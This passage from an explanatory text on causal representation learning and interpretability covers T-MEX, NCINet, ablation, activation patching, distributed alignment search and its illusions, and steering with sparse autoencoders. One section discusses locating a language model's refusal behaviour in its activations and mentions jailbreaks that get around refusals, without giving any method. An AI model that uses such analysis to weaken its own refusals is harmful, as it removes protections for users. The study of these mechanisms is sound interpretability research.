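For three coordinates and three variables, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the bound is $0.05 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$. For 50 of each, the false positives alone could contribute up to 122.5. Yao and colleagues state the bound for tests that use separate samples, but it also holds if all the tests share one sample, because averages add even when the errors are related.

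The recommended correction for tests that share a sample is Bonferroni–Holm. With nine tests, we compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, and stop rejecting at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the probability of any false rejection at 5% or below. It also lowers power, so we are more likely to miss a mixed coordinate.

### A simulation with three encoders

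In their main simulation, Yao and colleagues generate five variables from linear equations. $Z_1$ is a hidden confounder that influences both a treatment $Z_4$ and an outcome $Z_5$. The true effect of the treatment is 1, and a regression that ignores $Z_1$ would give 1.5. A single learned coordinate should measure only $Z_1$, so that we can adjust for it. Two other hidden variables, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, could contaminate that coordinate.

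The comparison covers an encoder trained for 50,001 steps, one trained for 51 steps, and a version of the first with $0.2 Z_2 - 0.1 Z_3$ added to its coordinate. Each score is averaged over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations each.

| Coordinate | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $Z_1$ | $R^2$ for $Z_2$ | $R^2$ for $Z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 |
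| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |

The first score, 6 mismatches in 50 datasets, is about what the bound predicts, since two true null hypotheses per dataset should produce about 5 false positives across all 50. The $R^2$ values for $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ wrongly favour the contaminated coordinate.

Yao and colleagues report that the error in the estimated treatment effect correlated strongly with T-MEX. In their equations, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are partly effects of the outcome, so adjusting for a coordinate contaminated by them creates a new bias. The equations and the $R^2$ values imply an error of about 0.22 for the contaminated coordinate.

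The simulation covers only three encoders and one set of equations, so it shows that the score can rank these cases correctly, but not that it tracks the error in general. A coordinate of pure noise would score about 1.05, because it would miss $Z_1$ and otherwise produce only the occasional false positive. That is better than the contaminated coordinate's 2.00, even though noise would leave all the confounding in place, with an error of 0.5.

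This happens because T-MEX counts mismatches without measuring their size. In the simulation already mentioned, where the mixture was so slight that the MCC rounded to 1.0000, T-MEX was 1.01. This correctly indicates a mixture but doesn't show that it hardly matters. A score of zero also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. With nonlinear equations, a perfect coordinate scored 0.01, but the average error in the treatment effect was still 0.15, compared with 0.54 for a mixed coordinate.

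The choice of test can also change the conclusion. Yao and colleagues used the projected covariance measure with linear regressions for the table, where the barely trained coordinate scored 1.18. It scored 0.80 with random forests, a more flexible method, and 0.16 with the KCI test. They call the results consistent because the three encoders stay in the same order. But someone who had only the KCI result would probably conclude that the barely trained coordinate was nearly as good as the fully trained one, which scored 0.04.

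Yao and colleagues also say that the barely trained coordinate mixes all three hidden variables. The mean and spread of its scores in the table imply one mismatch in 41 of the 50 datasets and two in the other nine. Either the coordinate contains only one of the unwanted variables, or the tests usually missed the other.

### Ants on video

Yao and colleagues then applied T-MEX to ISTAnt, a set of 44 recordings of ants in groups of three. In this randomised experiment, biologists treated some of the ants to see whether this changed how much the ants groomed each other. People had labelled only some of the recordings, so a classifier had to label the rest. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 classifiers with different settings on features from an existing image network.

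The important test here checks whether the predicted behaviour $\hat Y$ is independent of the treatment $T$ given the true behaviour $Y$. If it is not, the classifier's error rates differ between treated and untreated ants. Suppose treated ants groom in 30% of frames and untreated ants in 20%, and the classifier mislabels 5% of frames without grooming as grooming. If it detects 90% of real grooming in both groups, the measured rates are 30.5% and 22%, a difference of 8.5 percentage points when the true difference is 10. If it detects only 70% of grooming in treated ants but still 90% in untreated ants, the measured rate for treated ants falls to 24.5% and the difference to 2.5 points.

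Among the classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 had more accurate effect estimates than those with a T-MEX of 1. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the two groups by rank, gave a p-value of 0.0047. T-MEX needs only paired labels and predictions, while measuring the error in the effect estimate directly requires validation data that resemble the whole trial. The score could therefore help researchers choose a classifier when such data are unavailable.

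The p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. All the classifiers used the same image features and the same ants, and many differed only in their random starting values, so they are far from 2,400 independent experiments. Those with a score of 0 were also more accurate on average, which could account for some of their advantage. As the example shows, a classifier can have the same error rates in both groups, and so pass the test, but still underestimate the effect.

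### When a test finds nothing

T-MEX requires measurements of all the relevant true variables. For the street camera, we would need the rainfall, the river level and an umbrella count for each test picture. If those measurements contain errors, conditioning on them doesn't fully remove the influence of the true variables. Suppose the rain gauge has a random error whose variance is a quarter of the rainfall's. A coordinate that measures the rainfall perfectly has a partial correlation of 0.51 with the river level given the gauge reading, so the test would wrongly report a mixture.

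Conversely, if a true variable is an exact function of the others, T-MEX counts a mismatch even when the representation copies that variable perfectly. In the electric circuit, for example, the current and the resistance determine the voltage, so a perfect copy of the voltage is independent of it given the rest. Joshi and colleagues, who included T-MEX in their comparison, also list redundant variables among its weaknesses. They found that it needed about 500 samples to be reliable, and that none of the 62 papers they reviewed used it.

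Strong correlations have a milder form of the same effect. Suppose a coordinate equals the rain plus a tenth of the river level, plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. A partial correlation test then needs about 550 days of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the river level in the coordinate if rain and river level correlate at 0.8, and nearly 10,000 if they correlate at 0.99.

Conditioning on many variables causes further problems, especially for flexible tests. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 days of data leave about one day per combination, which is too little to compare. Yao and colleagues ran T-MEX with up to 50 variables and got average scores below 0.1. But every coordinate in that experiment was an exact copy of one variable, so the low scores show that false positives were rare, not that the tests would have detected a mixture. Exact copies are also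 an easy case, because once we know the original, a copy has no variation left that could correlate with anything by chance. Shah and Peters's guarantee for their test assumes that some variation remains, so it doesn't cover exact copies. When Yao and colleagues added independent noise to copies in another simulation, the average score rose from 0.01 to 0.39, although the coordinates still measured the right variables.

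Shah and Peters proved that larger samples do not remove the difficulty. Suppose a test for continuous variables is valid at the 5% level for every distribution in which $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$. Then, at any sample size, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every other distribution, so it has no useful power against any form of dependence.

The proof encodes one variable in the distant decimals of another. Suppose the river level is 3.27 metres and the coordinate is 1.6, and we replace the river level with 3.270000016. No realistic test would detect the change, but we can now read the coordinate from the new river level. Given that level, the coordinate adds no information about anything else, so conditional independence holds. A test that often rejects conditional independence on the original data would therefore also often reject it on the altered data, where it is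 true.

This obstacle does not arise without a conditioning variable, because we can shuffle the values of $A$ to see what results to expect under independence. Nor does it arise if $S$ takes only a few values, because we can then test within each group of equal $S$. For a continuous $S$, we need an assumption that rules out hidden decimals, such as that the average of $A$ changes smoothly with $S$. The validity of T-MEX therefore depends on assumptions about the variables as well as on data.

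Failing to reject a null hypothesis supports it only if the test had a good chance of rejecting it were it false. T-MEX counts a failure to reject as correct wherever the expected pattern has a zero, so a weak test can make a poor encoder look good. One safeguard is to deliberately contaminate a coordinate with the smallest amount of another variable that would matter for the task, and check how often the test detects it. Yao and colleagues' contaminated encoder is a check of this kind, but for only one mixture.

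### Do representations have the same causal relations as labels?

Whereas T-MEX compares coordinates with true variables, Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, compared representations with one another. They asked whether the representations of two attributes of a picture show the same causal relation as the attributes themselves when one attribute causes the other.

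Wang and Boddeti trained a separate network to predict each attribute and used the vector just before its final layer as the attribute's representation. A further network, NCINet, took 100 pairs of these vectors as input and predicted whether the first attribute causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. They trained NCINet on artificial vectors with a known causal direction, which they generated with five types of function.

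NCINet relies partly on the assumption that predicting an effect from its cause usually leaves a smaller error than predicting the cause from its effect. This assumption fails in the linear example with standardised variables, where predicting the river level from the rain leaves the same error, 0.36, as predicting the rain from the river level. When Wang and Boddeti tested NCINet on a type of function they had left out of its training, it was right 75.2% of the time on average. The best earlier method, RECI, which uses only the prediction errors, reached 71.4%, and guessing would give 33%.

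To obtain pictures with known relations between two attributes, they wrote probability tables for the attributes and selected pictures to match. One dataset consisted of computer-generated rooms, with floor colour and wall colour as the attributes. The other consisted of photographs of faces, and its attributes were whether the forehead was visible and whether the mouth was open. They split the pictures into subsets and measured how often the relation NCINet inferred from the representations matched the one they had built into the labels.

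| Relation between the labels | Rooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| First causes second | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Second causes first | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| First causes second, with a hidden common cause | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Second causes first, with a hidden common cause | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Neither causes the other (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.79 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Wang and Boddeti conclude that representations can have the same causal relations as the labels under controlled conditions and when the relations are strong. The match improved as the networks learned to predict the attributes and worsened when they overfitted. But in one case with faces, the match was only 0.09. Since NCINet makes many mistakes even on artificial data, we can't tell whether the representations or NCINet failed in that case. The perfect scores in the last row are not very informative by themselves, because RECI got them too, by outputting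 "neither" for almost every set of faces.

The selected pictures also don't determine which attribute is the cause in the known relations, because the same joint probabilities fit either causal direction, as with rain and the river level. Wang and Boddeti checked the direction with a method that prefers the explanation with less randomness, but they didn't change the floor's color to see whether the wall changed. The experiment tests whether representations preserve a statistical asymmetry between labels, which may or may not reflect causation.

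Separate networks compute the floor and wall representations from the same picture, so neither literally causes the other, and overwriting the floor representation would leave the wall representation unchanged.

The true relation between naturally occurring attributes was unknown, so Wang and Boddeti estimated it from the labels. In one collection of celebrity photographs, they estimated that smiling causes narrow eyes, and NCINet inferred the same relation from the representations in 82% of cases. In the other face dataset, they estimated that smiling has a weak effect on the visibility of the eyes, and NCINet's results matched this estimate for only about 20% of the subsets. They acknowledge that NCINet does poorly on weak relations, which are hard to distinguish from no relation.

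A more recent experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that representations can have the correct causal graph between them even when they fail to separate the underlying variables. They generated three variables with known causal relations, replaced the first with a blend of the first and second, and applied LiNGAM, a method that infers causal direction from linear relationships with non-Gaussian noise. It found the correct graph in 77 of 100 simulations. The noise in the second variable was tiny compared with the influence of the first, so the two were almost proportional and the blend was nearly a rescaled copy of the first. With a heavier mixture, LiNGAM might have found the wrong graph more often.

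## Testing whether a network uses a representation

A coordinate can track the river level perfectly and pass every independence test without affecting the network's predictions. Suppose a small street-camera network computes two numbers from each picture. The river unit is 1 if the river is high and 0 otherwise, and the umbrella unit is 1 if many umbrellas are open. The units agree on 95% of pictures. The network outputs "closed" whenever the river unit is 1, and the umbrella unit has no connection to the output.

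A probe trained on the umbrella unit alone predicts the network's output with 95% accuracy. But flipping the umbrella unit while the network processes a picture never changes the output, whereas flipping the river unit always does. Adding more pictures would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but would not reveal that the network doesn't use the umbrella unit.

In such a small network, we could simply look at the weights. In a large one, an activation can affect the output through thousands of routes, so researchers change the activation and observe how the output changes.

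### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes the information in an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Setting the river unit to zero changes the output from "closed" to "open" for every picture with a high river. The result of setting it to its average is harder to interpret. If the river is high in half of the pictures, the average is 0.5, a value the unit never takes. A network with a threshold of 0.4 would then output "closed" for every picture and one with a threshold of 0.6 would output "open", although the two networks behave identically on real pictures.

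Ablation can also miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose a network has two copies of the river unit and outputs "closed" if either is 1. Ablating one copy doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. Only ablating both shows that the network depends on them.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input, so that each inserted value is at least one the network really produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe the procedure in Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, with an example about landmarks:

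1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Store the activation of one component, such as the output of one layer.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.

If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

The direction of the patch matters. In the network with two river units, copying one unit from a high-river picture into a low-river picture changes the output to "closed", but the reverse patch leaves the output unchanged. The unit is sufficient to produce "closed" but not necessary, so an experimenter who tried only the first patch might wrongly call it *the* mechanism. Joshi and colleagues discuss this mistake in *Position* and endorse earlier advice to test both directions.

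### What a probe, an intervention and a counterfactual show about refusal

Joshi and colleagues' example of a language model that refuses some requests shows how much each kind of evidence supports. A probe compares $P(\text{refusal} \mid h)$ with $P(\text{refusal})$, where $h$ is a layer's activation. An intervention estimates $P(\text{refusal} \mid do(h = \tilde h))$ over a set of prompts, where $\tilde h$ is the new activation. A counterfactual concerns one prompt, such as a "jailbreak" worded to get around the model's refusals.

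| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether later layers use the information |
| Overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions | Whether other components can do the same, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
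| Changing the activation during one successful jailbreak produces a refusal | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same change works for any other prompt |

The probe's result could be due to a common cause. Earlier layers might represent some other property of the request, which affects both the activations at this layer and, by a separate route, the refusal.

The refusal rate can also stay the same when individual responses change, as in the drug trial where treatment changed which patients recovered but not how many.

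When a counterfactual question specifies the exact activation to change, researchers can run the same prompt with and without that change, using the same random numbers, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for such questions. Their caution is more apt for a question like "Would the model have refused if it had represented the request as harmful?", which doesn't specify which activations should change and which should stay fixed.

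### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Patching shows that an activation matters, but we often have a more specific hypothesis about what it represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests such hypotheses by writing down a simple algorithm and checking whether its variables behave like parts of the network. This kind of patch, called an interchange intervention, takes a base input and a source input and replaces part of the base's computation with the corresponding part of the source's. Making the same replacement in the algorithm gives the output we should see from the network if the hypothesis is right.

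Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the prediction is correct. For a set $D$ of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on the base input $b$ when the activation $h$ is set to its value on the source input $s$, and $A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when its variable $V$ is set to its value on $s$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

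For the camera network, the hypothesis that the river unit alone determines the output has an IIA of 1. To test the same hypothesis about the umbrella unit, for which the probe's accuracy was 95%, we copy that unit's value from a source picture and predict that the output will match that value. The output still depends on the river in the base picture. If each unit is 1 in half of the pictures and we choose the pairs at random, the prediction is correct 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

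### Distributed alignment search

A variable may correspond to a direction in activation space instead of a single unit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ represents the first input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first input in the algorithm gives (1, 1), so the output should be "true". But copying $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source while keeping $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base gives a sum of only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

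This is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 0.94. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always output "false" would score 0.75. If we instead swap the linear combination $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$, which equals $x_1$, and leave the perpendicular combination unchanged, the output is correct in all 16 cases.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically:

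1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each variable in the algorithm.
2. Multiply the layer's activations for the base and source by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to a variable with those from the source, and rotate back. If $M$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the new activation is
$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - M)\,R\,h_b + M\,R\,h_s\big].$$
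4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's weights.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network trained to compare pairs of objects. Given four objects, it has to output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true but (A, B, C, C) is false. One natural algorithm first determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. The table gives the IIA for this algorithm and two alternatives, using a network with 16 units per layer and an intervention size of 8.

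| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three algorithms solve the task, so their outputs cannot distinguish them. The interventions support the one that compares both pairs. A search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60 for that algorithm in the first layer, so the rotation was needed. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

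Even a perfect IIA does not establish what a variable represents. In a second experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether being in a taxi implies being in a car. DAS found dimensions that behaved exactly like a variable for the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues could split these dimensions into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The dimensions were therefore closer to a stored pair of words than to a stored relation, and later layers could compute the relation from that pair.

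A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

### Pathways that are normally dormant

DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired output when patched. Makelov and colleagues object that it might find one that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output

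$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

We now patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$, with 5 as the source input and 1 as the base. The source's hidden vector is $(5, 0, 5)$, and the patch changes the base's from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the direction carried the input. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of it to the dormant unit.

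Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each sentence named two people and then repeated one of the names, as in "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", and the model had to complete it with the name that appeared only once. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, aiming to make the model output the wrong name. They compared directions in an MLP layer with directions in the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their outputs. An MLP layer processes each token separately, and earlier work had found this one unimportant for the task.

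The MLP layer's 3,072 activations pass through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in such dimensions and patched again. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

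| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Switched names |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream did not depend mostly on such a part.

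In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), DAS's developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, argue that an IIA of about 4% is a failure to find anything and that the log-odds measure can exaggerate small effects. If the correct name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, its log-odds would halve without any change in the model's behaviour. The warning is fair, but the effect in GPT-2 was larger. The model's average log-odds of 3.5 correspond to odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a reduction of 46.7% lowers them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one decision, so three such effects together could reverse it.

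Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good explanations. They apply it to the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which is the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the part with no effect leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues describe patching the whole line spanned by the remaining vector, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. The output is then 5, so rescaling removes the objection, although Wu and colleagues say it would strengthen it.

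The toy example shows a different problem, because the dormant direction also passes the rescaled check. The output depends on only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a vector on that same line. In GPT-2, up to 768 dimensions remain, so the check can distinguish between directions.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and there is little reason to expect it to work for other facts.

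Part of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues see these directions as genuine facts about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden units would swap the roles of the good and bad directions, but they consider this unlikely to explain the GPT-2 result, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Patching shows that the direction can control the output, but not that ordinary inputs control the output through it.

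### Activations outside their natural range

Even when every patched value comes from a real input, the combination may be one that no input produces. Suppose a network's activations always lie on or inside the unit circle. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common intervention methods, including DAS, produced activations unlike those the network normally produces.

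They argue that a departure is harmless for many purposes if the later layers don't respond to it, but that it is a problem if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant. In one of their examples, a network with three hidden units outputs class A if the sum of the units' activations is positive and class B if it is zero. A common way to change B into A is to add the difference between the two classes' average activations at the previous layer.

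| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention produces the right output in both cases, so checking only the output would not distinguish them. In case 1, the intervention works entirely through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates.

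Grant and colleagues kept patched activations closer to natural ones by adding a penalty to DAS training. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In small artificial tasks, it also made the learned directions work better on new classes. The researchers acknowledge that staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of using a dormant pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

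*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how serious that risk is by adding dormant pathways to four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so they don't change the models' answers. Switching them off after an intervention shows whether its success depended on them. In a task of choosing between "he" and "she", when the pathways visibly pushed individual units outside their usual range, they supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. DAS therefore readily uses a suitable dormant pathway if one exists.

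Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign of misleading successes. Liu and Chen measured how well each score separated these successes, which needed an added pathway, from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the same task, distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations.

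Their own test instead forces each unit in later layers back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations did better in most of these cases.

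In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. This is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict Makelov and colleagues' finding, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect fewer problems than in MLP layers, and because the test can miss unusual combinations of in-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful interventions in a grammar task relied on out-of-range activity when DAS had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information.

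### When the map does the work

DAS uses a rotation, but the general definition of a match between network and algorithm allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the definition too permissive. Under five assumptions, some map perfectly matches any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text.
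- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each activation corresponds to only one input, the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables for that input and store them in separate coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. IIA would then be perfect even if the network never computed those variables.

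In experiments, training found such maps even for networks that don't solve the task. In the task with pairs of objects, flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights. They also scored near-perfectly in the third layer of trained networks, where rotations do badly. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, they reached 100% on language models with random weights, including models too small to learn the task even with full training.

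These maps worked on held-out sentences, but not when the sentences contained names absent from training. A map that has learned how the network represents names in general should also work for new names. Testing on new names therefore rules out some trivial maps, but passing this test would not prove that the network uses the algorithm.

Restricting the maps to rotations is another safeguard. In the largest model tested, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. But rotations would miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly. Researchers have reported nonlinear representations in small networks, such as one trained to repeat sequences of symbols. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no causal variable was yet known to have a nonlinear representation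 in a pretrained large language model. This is only limited support for linear maps, since most searches have used linear methods. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose the kind of map case by case, and that the results depend on an assumption about how networks represent information.

### Steering one concept without moving others

An intervention may affect more than its target. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate in correlational tests can be changed separately. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They ran these sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a long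 list of features, few of which are active at once.

Correlational measures suggested that the features were well separated. Most features were useful for predicting only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several features. A probe needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a feature might fail to affect its own concept but would rarely affect others.

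To test this, they picked the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its maximum. A probe on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. They defined selectivity as the size of the effect on the target divided by the total size of the effects on the values of the other three concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. A score below 1 means that the seven to nine side effects add up to more than the intended effect. With eight side effects, a typical one would be half as large as the intended effect at a score of 0.25, and about 15% as large at 0.84. The features are therefore still useful as controls, but their correlations did not indicate the side effects. Some concepts were much easier to change separately than average.

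When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00), so interactions between features didn't explain the side effects. Additive effects are compatible with poor selectivity. For example, suppose one feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, while another raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 2. Changing both features raises each concept by 3, as addition predicts, even though each feature affects both concepts.

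Some of the measured side effects may come from the experiment itself. Setting a feature to five times its maximum could push the activations far outside their natural range. Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects with probes on the final layer rather than in the text the model writes. If the probe directions for two concepts overlap, a change in one can register as a change in both. They checked that their probes predicted only the intended concepts on ordinary sentences, but the probes may not be as selective after such a strong intervention. Their data also covered only four concepts in artificially generated sentences.

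### From the network to the world

Suppose another camera network has the same two units but computes its output from the umbrella unit, giving "closed" when that unit is 1. The river unit has no connection to the output. The two networks agree on 95% of pictures. Interchange interventions on the umbrella unit now give an IIA of 1 without dormant pathways, unnatural activations or nonlinear maps, so the unit does cause this network's predictions.

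The unit still doesn't represent a cause of bridge closures. The interventions show that $P(\text{output} = \text{closed} \mid do(\text{unit} = 1)) = 1$, but opening more umbrellas in the town doesn't change how often the bridge closes. Patching the unit would give a perfect score even on the sunny morning of the free umbrellas, when the network wrongly outputs "closed", because the score measures how well the network matches an algorithm, not whether its output is correct about the bridge.

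Patching may not establish that the unit stands for umbrellas. If the source picture shows a flood with many umbrellas and the base picture shows a dry street, the patch changes the output in the same way whether the unit responds to umbrellas or to the river. To tell which, we need pictures that differ in only one respect, such as a flooded street with the umbrellas open and the same street with them folded. If the unit drops to 0 when the umbrellas are folded, it responds to umbrellas in pictures. To find out whether umbrellas affect the bridge, we would have to change the number of umbrellas in the town.

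## Which actions count as interventions on a representation

Not every action that changes the number of umbrellas in a town is an intervention on umbrellas alone. The council could hand out free umbrellas on a sunny morning, or it could hold an umbrella parade on the bridge and close it to traffic. The parade wouldn't show that umbrellas close bridges, because it changes two things at once. We can exclude it on those grounds because we know how parades work. But if we could exclude an action just because its result contradicted our causal model, no experiment could count against any model.

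*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) formalizes this worry as a theorem. The problem is worse for learned representations than for umbrellas, because people rarely agree on what it would mean to change only one learned coordinate.

### An experiment that cannot fail

They begin with an invented conversation. Omar has measured two quantities, $A$ and $B$, which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Both average 0, their variances are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Two models fit his data exactly:

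$$A := N_1,\;\; B := A + N_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad B := N_3,\;\; A := \tfrac12 B + N_4.$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$ have variance 1, $N_3$ has variance 2 and $N_4$ has variance ½.

Sofia is certain that $A$ causes $B$. She tells Omar to set $B$ to 5 and predicts that $A$ will keep its usual distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Omar makes three attempts:

1. $A$ now averages 2 with variance 4, and $B$ averages 0 with variance 7. Sofia points out that $B$ is not 5.
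2. $B$ is always 5, but $A$ is always 1. Sofia objects that Omar also intervened on $A$.
3. $B$ is always 5, and $A$ has its usual distribution. Sofia declares that she was right.

Her first objection is reasonable, but her second makes her prediction impossible to refute. She originally predicted that if Omar made $B$ equal 5, $A$ would keep its usual distribution, and the second attempt contradicts this. She now predicts that if Omar makes $B$ equal 5 *without changing the distribution of $A$*, then $A$ will keep its usual distribution, which is true whichever variable is the cause.

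A rival who believes that $B$ causes $A$ could do the same. Her model predicts that setting $B$ to 5 gives $A$ an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. When the third attempt doesn't produce this, she can object that Omar must have interfered with $A$ as well, and ask him to keep trying until he gets that average.

### Actions, representations, models and interpretations

The word "intervention" in this conversation refers both to an operation in Sofia's model and to something Omar does. To separate the two, Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish four things:

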